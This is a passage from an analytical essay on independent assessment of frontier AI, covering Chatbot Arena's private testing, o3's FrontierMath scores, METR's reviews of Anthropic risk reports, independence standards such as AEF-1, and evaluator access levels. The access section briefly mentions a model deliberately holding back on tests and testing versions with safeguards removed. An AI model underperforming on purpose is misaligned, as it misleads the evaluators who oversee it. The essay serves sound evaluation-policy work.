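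This was not an experiment, so some of the gap could have causes other than bias. For example, companies may choose to pay for trials of treatments already likely to succeed. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks of research quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. If sponsors bias their results, they probably do it through choices those checks don't cover, such as which rival drug to compare with, at what dose, and which results to publish.

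Heres and colleagues (2006) found an extreme case in trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. The paper's title gives an example in which olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine. All of these trials could have been run competently despite this pattern. Similarly, rerunning a developer's published evaluation code would reveal little about this kind of bias.

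### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site scores each model by which others it beat or lost to, much as chess ratings score players. Its organisers don't build the models they rank, so by most definitions they are outside assessors.

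Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names and publish only the score of the model they chose to release. They counted 27 such models from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic labs.

In a test of what a developer could gain from multiple submissions, two identical copies of a small model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

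Arena, which runs the site, pointed out that the margins of error on the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose which score to publish can pick the one that chance raised.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulations. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much spread the researchers assumed between scores. Arena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as the released model collects new votes.

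The method behind the table above gives a rough check. The identical copies had margins of about plus or minus 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if those are the usual 95% margins. With that error, the best of 27 equally good models would gain a little over 20 points from luck. That is much closer to Arena's figure than to 100, but it is enough to change the ranking when four models are within 17 points of each other.

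New votes correct for luck but not for tuning. If a developer picks the version whose style voters like best, voters will go on liking it. Arena regards this as a real improvement and says a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Whether the model is really better depends on how well voters' tastes match what users need. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. With the most data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks improved little. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by a judge model, so the result is weak evidence about scores from human voters.

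Arena also says that any developer may test as many private versions as the site has room for, and that its testing policy has been public since March 2024. It promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the resulting score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first public reply skipped the most interesting point, that developers could hide unflattering scores.

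The critics also had a stake, since eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the site. They disclosed this. Their central complaint still holds up, because anyone can see that the rules allowed selective publication. Having an outsider run the test did not prevent selective publication.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI wrote them with professional mathematicians and keeps most of them private. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of them, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April and found that it solved about 10%.

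Epoch AI itself listed three innocent explanations for the difference. OpenAI may have used a better harness, or allowed the model more computing per problem. It had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. OpenAI staff added that they had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use, so the two tests were of slightly different versions of the model. TechCrunch (2025) noted in *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* that the chart OpenAI published in December also included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's.

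OpenAI may well have reported its number truthfully, but the 25% that people remembered came from a set-up that customers could not buy. Epoch AI's test gave customers a better idea of the performance they would get.

Epoch AI was only partly an outsider, though, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only on the day of the o3 announcement, several weeks after it had published the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI's staff said that their contract had prevented them from disclosing it sooner, and that they should have negotiated harder. They also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and they arranged a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. Epoch AI still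 published a score that was less than half the one OpenAI had reported.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Outsiders can also disagree with a developer without running any tests. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One question it considers is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, which its safety policy treats as a warning sign. In August 2026 Anthropic said this had not happened yet, though the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident" of this than before.

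METR read a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report along with other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested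 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both phrases describe 1.97 accurately, but they leave different impressions, and the company had a reason to prefer the more reassuring one. This is a mild case, though, because Anthropic had recorded its doubts in the private version and gave METR the data that METR used to criticise it. The true figure is also very uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study whose most informative evidence Anthropic mostly redacted, estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before. According to Brinsa, METR's staff would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on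 what it had observed.

METR also found an apparent blind spot in Anthropic's February 2026 report, which discussed the danger of AI fully automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that the argument missed the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. By November, that possibility had become the main subject of debate. METR also gives credit, judging in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

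### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

A developer may not act on an outside assessor's finding, even when it is correct. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, tries to measure how often companies respond. It covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of 1,120 findings in those reports, it counted 211 as identifying a possible safety hazard in a particular developer's models, and classed 179 of these as significant risks.

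For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those led to binding action.

The 86% is probably higher than the share of findings that companies ignored. A company may fix a fault without announcing the fix, especially if announcing it would help attackers, or may announce it without crediting whoever found the fault. The researchers also could not compare this figure with how often companies act on their own staff's findings, which mostly stay private. Outsiders do find hazards, but there is little public evidence that their work makes models safer. An internal tester whom the chief executive listens to may sometimes achieve more.

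### What builders do better

Builders also have advantages as testers. They know which prompts suit their model, which tools it has learned to use and how much computing it needs, so they are often better at elicitation. An outsider with two weeks and a standard harness can easily score a model too low. If Epoch AI's 10% score for o3 came partly from a weaker set-up, OpenAI's 25% was the better guide to what the system could do at its best. For a dangerous ability, an outsider's underestimate could give false reassurance, which is worse than an inflated score in an advertisement.

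Builders can also test earlier. They can run an evaluation halfway through training and adjust the training if the result worries them, while outsiders often begin shortly before release or after it. By then a serious fault is hard to fix, and people may already be using the model.

Builders also have data that outsiders lack. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses METR's findings on Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He argues that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen one sudden jump and no lasting change in the rate of progress, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading untenable. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and that METR's own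 team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR could question Anthropic's wording only because Anthropic had shown it the figures.

These are good reasons to keep builders involved in testing, but they don't justify leaving the judgement to them. A developer can share most of its advantages by giving an outsider its best prompts, its tools and early access to the model, but it will still have a stake in the result. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) is an example of what outsiders can do. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She compared METR's public findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold.

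### What an internal non-developer can fix

NIST would accept an assessor who works for the company but did not build the system. At the 40-person company, a security engineer tests a prescription model with help from the staff pharmacist. They can make up for most of the builders' blind spots, because the pharmacist knows how nurses misspell drug names and neither of them has spent a year working on the design. They could still miss assumptions that the whole company shares. If everyone there thinks of the product as a hospital tool, nobody may test what happens when a patient's daughter uses it at home.

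They can also prevent tuning to the test by writing new questions and keeping them from the engineers. But if the security engineer reports a score every month and the engineers adjust the model each time, they will gradually tune it to her questions without ever reading them. She would need to replace the questions from time to time and save some for the final decision.

She can only partly solve the problem of reporting only the best of many runs. By recording every run, she can give the chief executive an honest picture, but the company still decides what to publish, and a hospital reading its brochure can't tell whether the 84% was typical. The hospital needs an outsider who either tests the version on sale and is free to publish any result, or makes the developer commit in advance to releasing every score. Chatbot Arena did neither for its private tests.

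Only an outsider can have no stake in the answer. Moving the security engineer to a different reporting line should help, as the surveillance team at the credit-rating agency suggests, but she still has a stake in the company. An outside firm that the company picks, pays and can drop next year has a stake too. In Gujarat, such firms reported far more honestly once the plants could no longer choose and pay them and someone began to check their readings.

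## What makes an assessor independent, and who qualifies?

The auditors in Gujarat worked outside the plants they audited, and many still reported what the plants' owners wanted. Independence therefore requires more than working outside the company. It has several parts, and an assessor can have some and lack others, so it helps to check each one separately.

### Five parts of independence

NIST cites IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software and other systems, alongside Measure 1.3. The standard divides independence into three forms. Checkers have technical independence if they did not help develop the system and form their own view of what it should do and how it could fail. Where possible, they also use their own tools, because a fault in the developers' tools could hide a fault in the product. Checkers have managerial independence if an organisation separate from the developers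 decides what to check, how and when. They have financial independence if the developers don't control their budget, and so can't stop an awkward inquiry by cutting its funding.

All three forms of independence come in degrees. In the strictest arrangement under the standard, an outside body has all three in full. In the loosest, which the standard calls "embedded", the checkers come from the developing organisation and work alongside its engineers. AI companies also use "embedded" for outside evaluators with access close to that of their own staff, so the word alone doesn't show how independent an evaluator is.

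The EU's AI Office uses similar categories. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a workshop in July 2026, describes a plan to score evaluators on qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free from a developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". If the AI Office publishes the scores, a company that signed the Code of Practice will find it harder to claim it couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

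IEEE 1012 suits projects in which a customer orders both the software and the check and reads the findings itself. AI evaluations are often published, and the people who run them come from a small field, so editorial control and personal ties also need checking. Editorial control is the power to decide what the published report contains. IEEE 1012 treats free reporting as part of managerial independence, but editorial control needs a separate check because a developer can let an assessor choose every test and still cut the findings. Personal ties include shares, past and future jobs, family and friendships.

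| Part | Test question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Did the assessors stay out of building the system, and did they choose their own tests? | Every test question came from the developer |
| Managerial | Who can narrow the scope or end the work early? | The developer drops a topic after seeing early results |
| Financial | What would the assessors lose by publishing a bad result? | One developer supplies half of their income |
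| Editorial | Who approves the final text? | The developer can delete a finding without readers knowing |
| Personal | Do any assessors own the developer's shares, want a job there, or have close friends or family on its staff? | A member of the team is discussing a job with the developer |

Most of the questions are about whether a developer could pressure an assessor, because actual pressure rarely leaves a record. An assessor who knows that the contract is coming up for renewal can feel pressure without any threat from the developer.

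### Six kinds of assessor

The next table gives typical ratings. "Good" means that the assessor usually passes the test question.

| Assessor | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Editorial | Personal | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | None | None | None | None | None | Early tests and strong elicitation |
| Separate internal team | Good | Some, if it reports to the board | None | None | Weak, since members may own shares and know the builders | Finding blind spots before release |
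| Paid contractor | Good | Depends on the contract | Weak, since it wants the next contract | Depends on the contract | Varies | Specialist work to a deadline |
| Donation-funded nonprofit | Good | Good, but the developer controls access | Good towards the developer, weaker towards donors | Depends on the terms of access | Often weak, since the field is small | A public second opinion based on private data |
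| Government institute | Good | Good towards the developer, weaker towards ministers | Good towards the developer, weaker towards ministers | Its government may keep findings secret | Varies | Tests that need secret knowledge, such as of weapons |
| Uninvited academic | Good | Good | Usually good, but grants and free credits need checking | Good | Varies | Testing what customers actually get |

Academics who work without the developer's invitation are the most independent assessors, largely because they need so little from the developer. But they can't see much beyond the product it sells. Nonprofits and government institutes can get more access, but usually only while the developer agrees to it.

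The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessment complements the work of internal teams. It says outsiders can, "where appropriate", confirm results, use methods independent of the company's and fill gaps in expertise. This division of labour is sensible as long as the company isn't the only judge of what is appropriate.

Contractors are the hardest group to rate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It names as evaluators the nonprofits METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to business customers. Accenture is so large that Anthropic probably accounts for little of its income, so it may well meet Anthropic's condition.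 The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out other significant commercial business between an embedded evaluator and the company, and it is less clear that Accenture meets that condition.

### AEF-1, clause by clause

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the most detailed attempt so far to define independence for AI evaluators. The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, founded and chaired by the nonprofit Transluce, whose *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025. The standard's full title begins "Minimum Operating Conditions", and it comes with a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes and criticises the standard's main clauses on independence in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

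Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator," where the provider is the company whose system the evaluator tests. This rules out a subsidiary or a firm whose budget the provider sets, but not a firm controlled by a competitor. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under section 2.4(3), but section 2.2 would not bar it from assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A rival's influence would tend to make an assessor too harsh, which is a problem for OpenAI but less dangerous for the public than leniency.

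*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for regular outside audits of the leading developers, cites AEF-1 for two other conditions. The first is that payment must not depend on the results. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a good score, but it doesn't remove the evaluator's hope of another contract. The second is that evaluators must be able to define their own metrics, decide how to draw out the behaviour they are testing for, and set the criteria for success or failure. This is close to what IEEE 1012 means by technical independence.

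Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed" conflicts of interest. This duty is broad, but the specific questions under it are narrower. The question in Section 2.4(5) is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the provider or a direct competitor. Someone who left the provider last month or will join it next month can truthfully answer no.

Bak-Coleman found cases of this kind. A member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered "No" on simultaneous employment. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. A third researcher moved from OpenAI to METR and worked on a METR report covering OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier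 job.

The job talks are the most worrying of these, because a person who hopes to be hired has an immediate reason to please. But Bak-Coleman learned of them from METR's own disclosures in the same assessment. The general duty in section 2.4 can therefore lead a conscientious evaluator to disclose a conflict that the checklist misses, but a checklist is most needed for evaluators who are not conscientious.

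The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission. With a sentence or two, the Forum could add a similar period to section 2.4(5), along with a question about job offers and negotiations. It could also ask about more relatives, since the checklist doesn't require an evaluator to disclose shares he has given to his sister.

Two of Bak-Coleman's criticisms are harder to fix by redrafting AEF-1. An evaluator who wants the developer to invite it back has a reason to go easy on it, and disclosure can't remove that reason. An evaluator's donors may also own shares in AI companies, and AEF-1 doesn't require anyone to disclose this. Evaluators could ask donors about their holdings, but many would refuse, and some hold shares through funds whose contents they don't follow.

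Evaluators also wrote their own standard. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) identifies staff, board members and funders that several of the Forum's members share. For instance, one METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman concludes that the evaluations are "clearly captured", but his examples show only that the checklist misses some ties, not that any of those ties changed a finding.

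### Equity, revenue and disclosure in *Frontier AI Auditing*

NIST's Measure 1.3 allows employees who didn't build a system to assess it, but Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit teams too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance, wherever those teams sit in the organisation.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and would require everyone else on the audit to disclose any shares they hold. Lead auditors would also have to disclose indirect conflicts, but it is less clear what counts as one. An ordinary pension fund may own shares in Google, or in a company that owns part of a smaller AI developer, and few people could avoid all such holdings. Brundage and colleagues leave the detailed rules for these cases to later work.

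An audit firm should not depend materially on any one client for revenue. Revenue is "material" when it could reasonably seem to threaten the auditor's independence, and other professions often draw the line at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that those figures suit AI, because there are so few frontier developers. A firm that audits only frontier developers and earns the same from each needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its fees, and ten to keep each down to 10%. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and a firm that audited all six for equal fees would get about 17% of its revenue from each.

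Brundage and colleagues see two solutions, raising the threshold or using a firm that also works outside frontier AI. The second seems better because a firm with hospital and bank clients can survive losing an AI developer as a client, whereas raising the threshold leaves the firm dependent. The firm's other work must not include consulting for the companies it audits, since Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and such services.

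Beyond a one-off disclosure form, they propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't keep switching auditors until one accepts a narrow scope.

Several of the authors work at METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do these audits, so they have an interest in more auditing, but less obviously in strict rules about who may do it.

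### METR as a test case

METR has published more about its independence than most evaluators, so it is a good case to check against the five parts. It easily meets the technical part, since it doesn't build the models and has developed its own methods. Its managerial independence is more limited, because it chooses how to study a company but needs the company's permission to start.

METR is more financially independent of AI companies than a paid contractor is. Its funding comes from foundations, pooled charitable funds, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. However, it does accept large amounts of free model usage.

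Anthropic's editorial control over METR's reviews varies by agreement. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the METR review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, Anthropic redacted material from METR's larger assessment, but METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

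Personal ties are the weakest point in METR's independence. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of the outside evaluators that AI companies should embed, and compared the idea to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR could not be one. The argument has five parts:

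- METR's friendships with company staff would disqualify a financial auditor.
- METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- Free tokens are worth millions of dollars, so taking them while refusing cash isn't independence.
- Some of METR's money comes indirectly from people who have invested in Anthropic.
- Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

METR's policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report. This is weaker than the standard Gyges applies to accountants, under which someone who had lived with or dated a person at the audited firm would normally have to stand aside. Readers who learn of a friendship through disclosure still don't know how much to discount the findings. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be cheap and more informative than a general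 statement about social ties.

It matters what METR uses its free tokens for. Tokens for testing a developer's own model are like a car lent to a crash tester, which nobody calls a fee. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. On the Anthropic assessment, it used them mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That looks more like a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to pay for the analysis. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing the market value of what it receives from each company, which readers could compare with the 10% or 15% that auditors in other fields use.

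Gyges's point about donors starts with Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off, and it later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR but admits to having no proof. METR bans donations from employees of AI companies but not from investors in them, so its policy wouldn't stop a grant like this even if the suspicion were right.

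It isn't clear which way such donors would push METR. As shareholders, they gain if Anthropic looks safe, but they also give away large sums because they think AI is dangerous. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk. Those ties might make an assessor too ready to find danger, while friendships at the company might make one too ready to reassure, and we shouldn't expect the two biases to cancel out.

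Gyges is right that METR lacks staff and authority, and no conflict-of-interest policy could fix either. METR's website lists 25 technical staff apart from its leaders. Bot Mutiny puts the team inside Anthropic at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. That was enough to study one question, the pace of AI research, but far too little to watch a whole company. METR also has no legal power, and Anthropic can dismiss it, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

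But Gyges wrote before METR published its autumn findings. In November, METR publicly questioned Anthropic's position on its early warning threshold, which an assessor protecting its friends would probably have avoided. This is only modest evidence of independence, since a finding of fast progress fits the concerns of many of METR's supporters, but it counts against the view that the ties make METR's work worthless. METR provides a useful second opinion on Anthropic, but Amodei goes too far in comparing it to a bank supervisor.

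### Who pays the assessor?

Every way of paying assessors leaves them open to pressure from somebody. If the developer pays a fee, the pressure comes from the developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. Fees do have the advantages that they grow with the amount of work and don't depend on charity or a government budget. Brundage and colleagues would still like the field to move away from developer fees before they become standard practice.

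Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies pay into a shared fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none spends too long with one company. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, that is about $10 million to $50 million each, which they compare to the audit fees of large American firms.

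A shared fund makes it harder for one company to punish one assessor, but the companies could still act together to cut their contributions or press for lenient rules on who qualifies. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which the same companies run, to start the fund. Fixed contributions, agreed several years ahead, would reduce the risk.

A government can run its own institute or organise private auditors. A tax-funded institute doesn't depend on developers for money, but it is exposed to pressure from ministers who may want the country's AI companies to do well. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. They acknowledge that partisan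 influence over federal agencies is growing, and their clearinghouse would be exposed to it too. The bigger weakness is that participation is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor could leave.

An assessor funded by donations doesn't need the developer's money, but it depends on its donors continuing to give. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support a profession. Donors also decide which risks get attention, so an evaluator funded by grants to study catastrophic risks has little reason to check whether a model gives nurses bad advice about drug doses.

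The shared fund and the clearinghouse most resemble the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, so they are probably the best of these options. Any of the four would also need a budget for tokens. If the fund pays the assessors' salaries but the developer supplies the model for free, the developer still controls something the assessors can't work without.

### Would strict rules leave anyone competent?

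These rules could exclude nearly everyone who knows how to test a frontier model, a concern Brundage and colleagues take seriously. Many of the leading experts have worked for AI developers and still hold shares in them, which are hard to sell at short notice while the company is private. A team with no ties to developers but no experience could easily miss a dangerous ability.

Incompetent assessment can also do harm by looking like a safeguard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It points to New York City's hiring law, which has a firm rule on independence, but whose audits seem to cover too little to have changed employers' behaviour much.

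But the objection applies only to rules that exclude people. Disclosure rules can be as strict as anyone likes without excluding any experts. If the Forum adopted PNAS's 48-month period today, it would cover work since December 2022, just after ChatGPT launched. Almost everyone who had helped build a modern chatbot for a company would have to declare it, but they could all keep working.

Assessors with a conflict of interest can be excluded from certain roles instead of whole projects. According to Bak-Coleman, two American heart associations let experts with ties to a drug company discuss medical guidelines but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor with no direct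 stake.

The lead auditor might then be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that lead auditors personally sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead a reason to understand the work, but a lead who lacks the relevant knowledge still can't judge it.

Few people know how to get the best performance out of an unreleased frontier model, but much of an assessment takes other skills, so the shortage affects only part of the work. Brundage and colleagues expect law firms, accountants and security testers to take part, many of whom have never worked for an AI developer.

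Friendships are harder to deal with, because in a small field almost everyone knows someone at the large companies. A rule against all friendships would exclude almost everyone, so a workable rule has to cover only close ties, such as partners, relatives, housemates and recent colleagues. It should apply most strictly to whoever decides the report's conclusions.

In the hospital's drug test, a former engineer of the developer could advise on prompts and tools. A pharmacist and a statistician with no ties to the developer would choose the questions, score the answers and sign the report. If the engineer's advice changed the score, the pharmacist and statistician could publish the scores with and without it, and readers could judge how much to rely on advice from someone with a stake in the result.

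## How much must an outside assessor see and be free to publish?

The pharmacist and the statistician can publish everything about their drug test because they tested a product that any hospital can buy. They would need access or information that only the developer can provide to find out whether its next model could help a poisoner, or whether it really runs the safety tests it describes. Developers usually attach conditions, including limits on what an assessor may publish, so an assessor can learn a great deal but be unable to share most of it.

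### From the public product to the staff

How much an assessor needs to see depends on the claim they want to make. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time to work.

An assessor with access only to the public product can measure how often it tells nurses the wrong dose, but can't reliably judge what the underlying model could do, because the product's filters may block dangerous answers that the model would otherwise give. Usage limits may also leave the assessor with too few answers for reliable statistics. And the assessor can only find dangers after the product has been released.

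A programming interface (API) lets the assessor's own software send questions to the model, which makes it practical to ask 1,000 questions ten times each. The assessor can usually fix the settings and name the model version, so the score is easier to reproduce. If the developer opens the interface before launch, there is still time to act on a bad result.

To test for dangerous abilities, the assessor needs a version of the model without safeguards. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse requests, and switch off the classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers. If this version can't explain how to make a nerve agent, the public version presumably can't either. If this version can, safety depends on the safeguards, which the assessor can then test separately.

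Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer may hide or summarise this text in the public product. An assessor who can read the raw text can often tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the knowledge or because it was holding back. Otherwise, the two kinds of failure can look the same.

Charnock and colleagues call everything up to this point black-box access, because the assessor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gave each possible answer. An assessor who sees that the model gave B 51% and C 49% learns more than one who sees only "B", and needs fewer repeats to get a stable score. White-box access lets the assessor examine all the model's internal workings and train it further, which allows a much tougher test. If assessors train a model hard on a dangerous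 task and it still fails, they have good reason to think the model lacks the ability.

None of this shows whether a company does what it promises. To check that, an assessor needs access to the company's documents and staff. When METR reviewed an earlier pilot risk report from Anthropic, it used existing internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such access can also expose small errors. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using some non-public material, and found that the company had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it judged the evidence in the report inadequate and agreed only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests.

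| What the assessor gets | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support | Who else could repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public product | "Nurses who use this get a wrong dose 4% of the time" | "The model doesn't know how to make a poison" | Anyone, until the product changes |
| An API with a fixed version | "This version scores 76%, give or take 3 points" | "It would score the same without its safeguards" | Anyone with an account, until the developer retires the version |
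| A version without safeguards | "Someone who got past the filters could learn to make this poison" | "It failed our other tasks because it couldn't do them" | Another assessor whom the developer invites |
| Raw reasoning | "It seems to have tried and got the chemistry wrong" | "Its written reasoning leaves nothing out" | Another assessor whom the developer invites |
| Internals and further training | "It failed even after we trained it for the task" | "The company keeps its filters switched on" | Another assessor whom the developer invites |
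| Documents and staff | "The company ran the tests it described" | "The staff told us everything" | Almost nobody, since people answer differently the second time |

The EU Code of Practice requires developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't describe it in detail. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for models significantly more capable than earlier ones. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, and might suit even larger jumps in capability, or cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result.

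These levels give developers and assessors common terms, but choosing between them is partly circular. Someone, usually the developer, has to decide that a model poses little risk before assessors get the access they would need to check that judgment. It's also hard to see why a company would invite outsiders to test a model before release if the results could not affect whether it releases the model.

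Time can matter as much as depth of access. Charnock and colleagues found that the time outside evaluators had with a model before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A month with an ordinary API may well be more useful than four days with a model's internals, because assessors need time to find mistakes in their own set-up.

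### METR inside Anthropic

The three levels are for testing models, but some of the most important questions are about the companies that build them. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access", following its promise in the White House accord to work with outside auditors. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

The METR team wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny reports that the team worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with staff. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes data on training runs and computing, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

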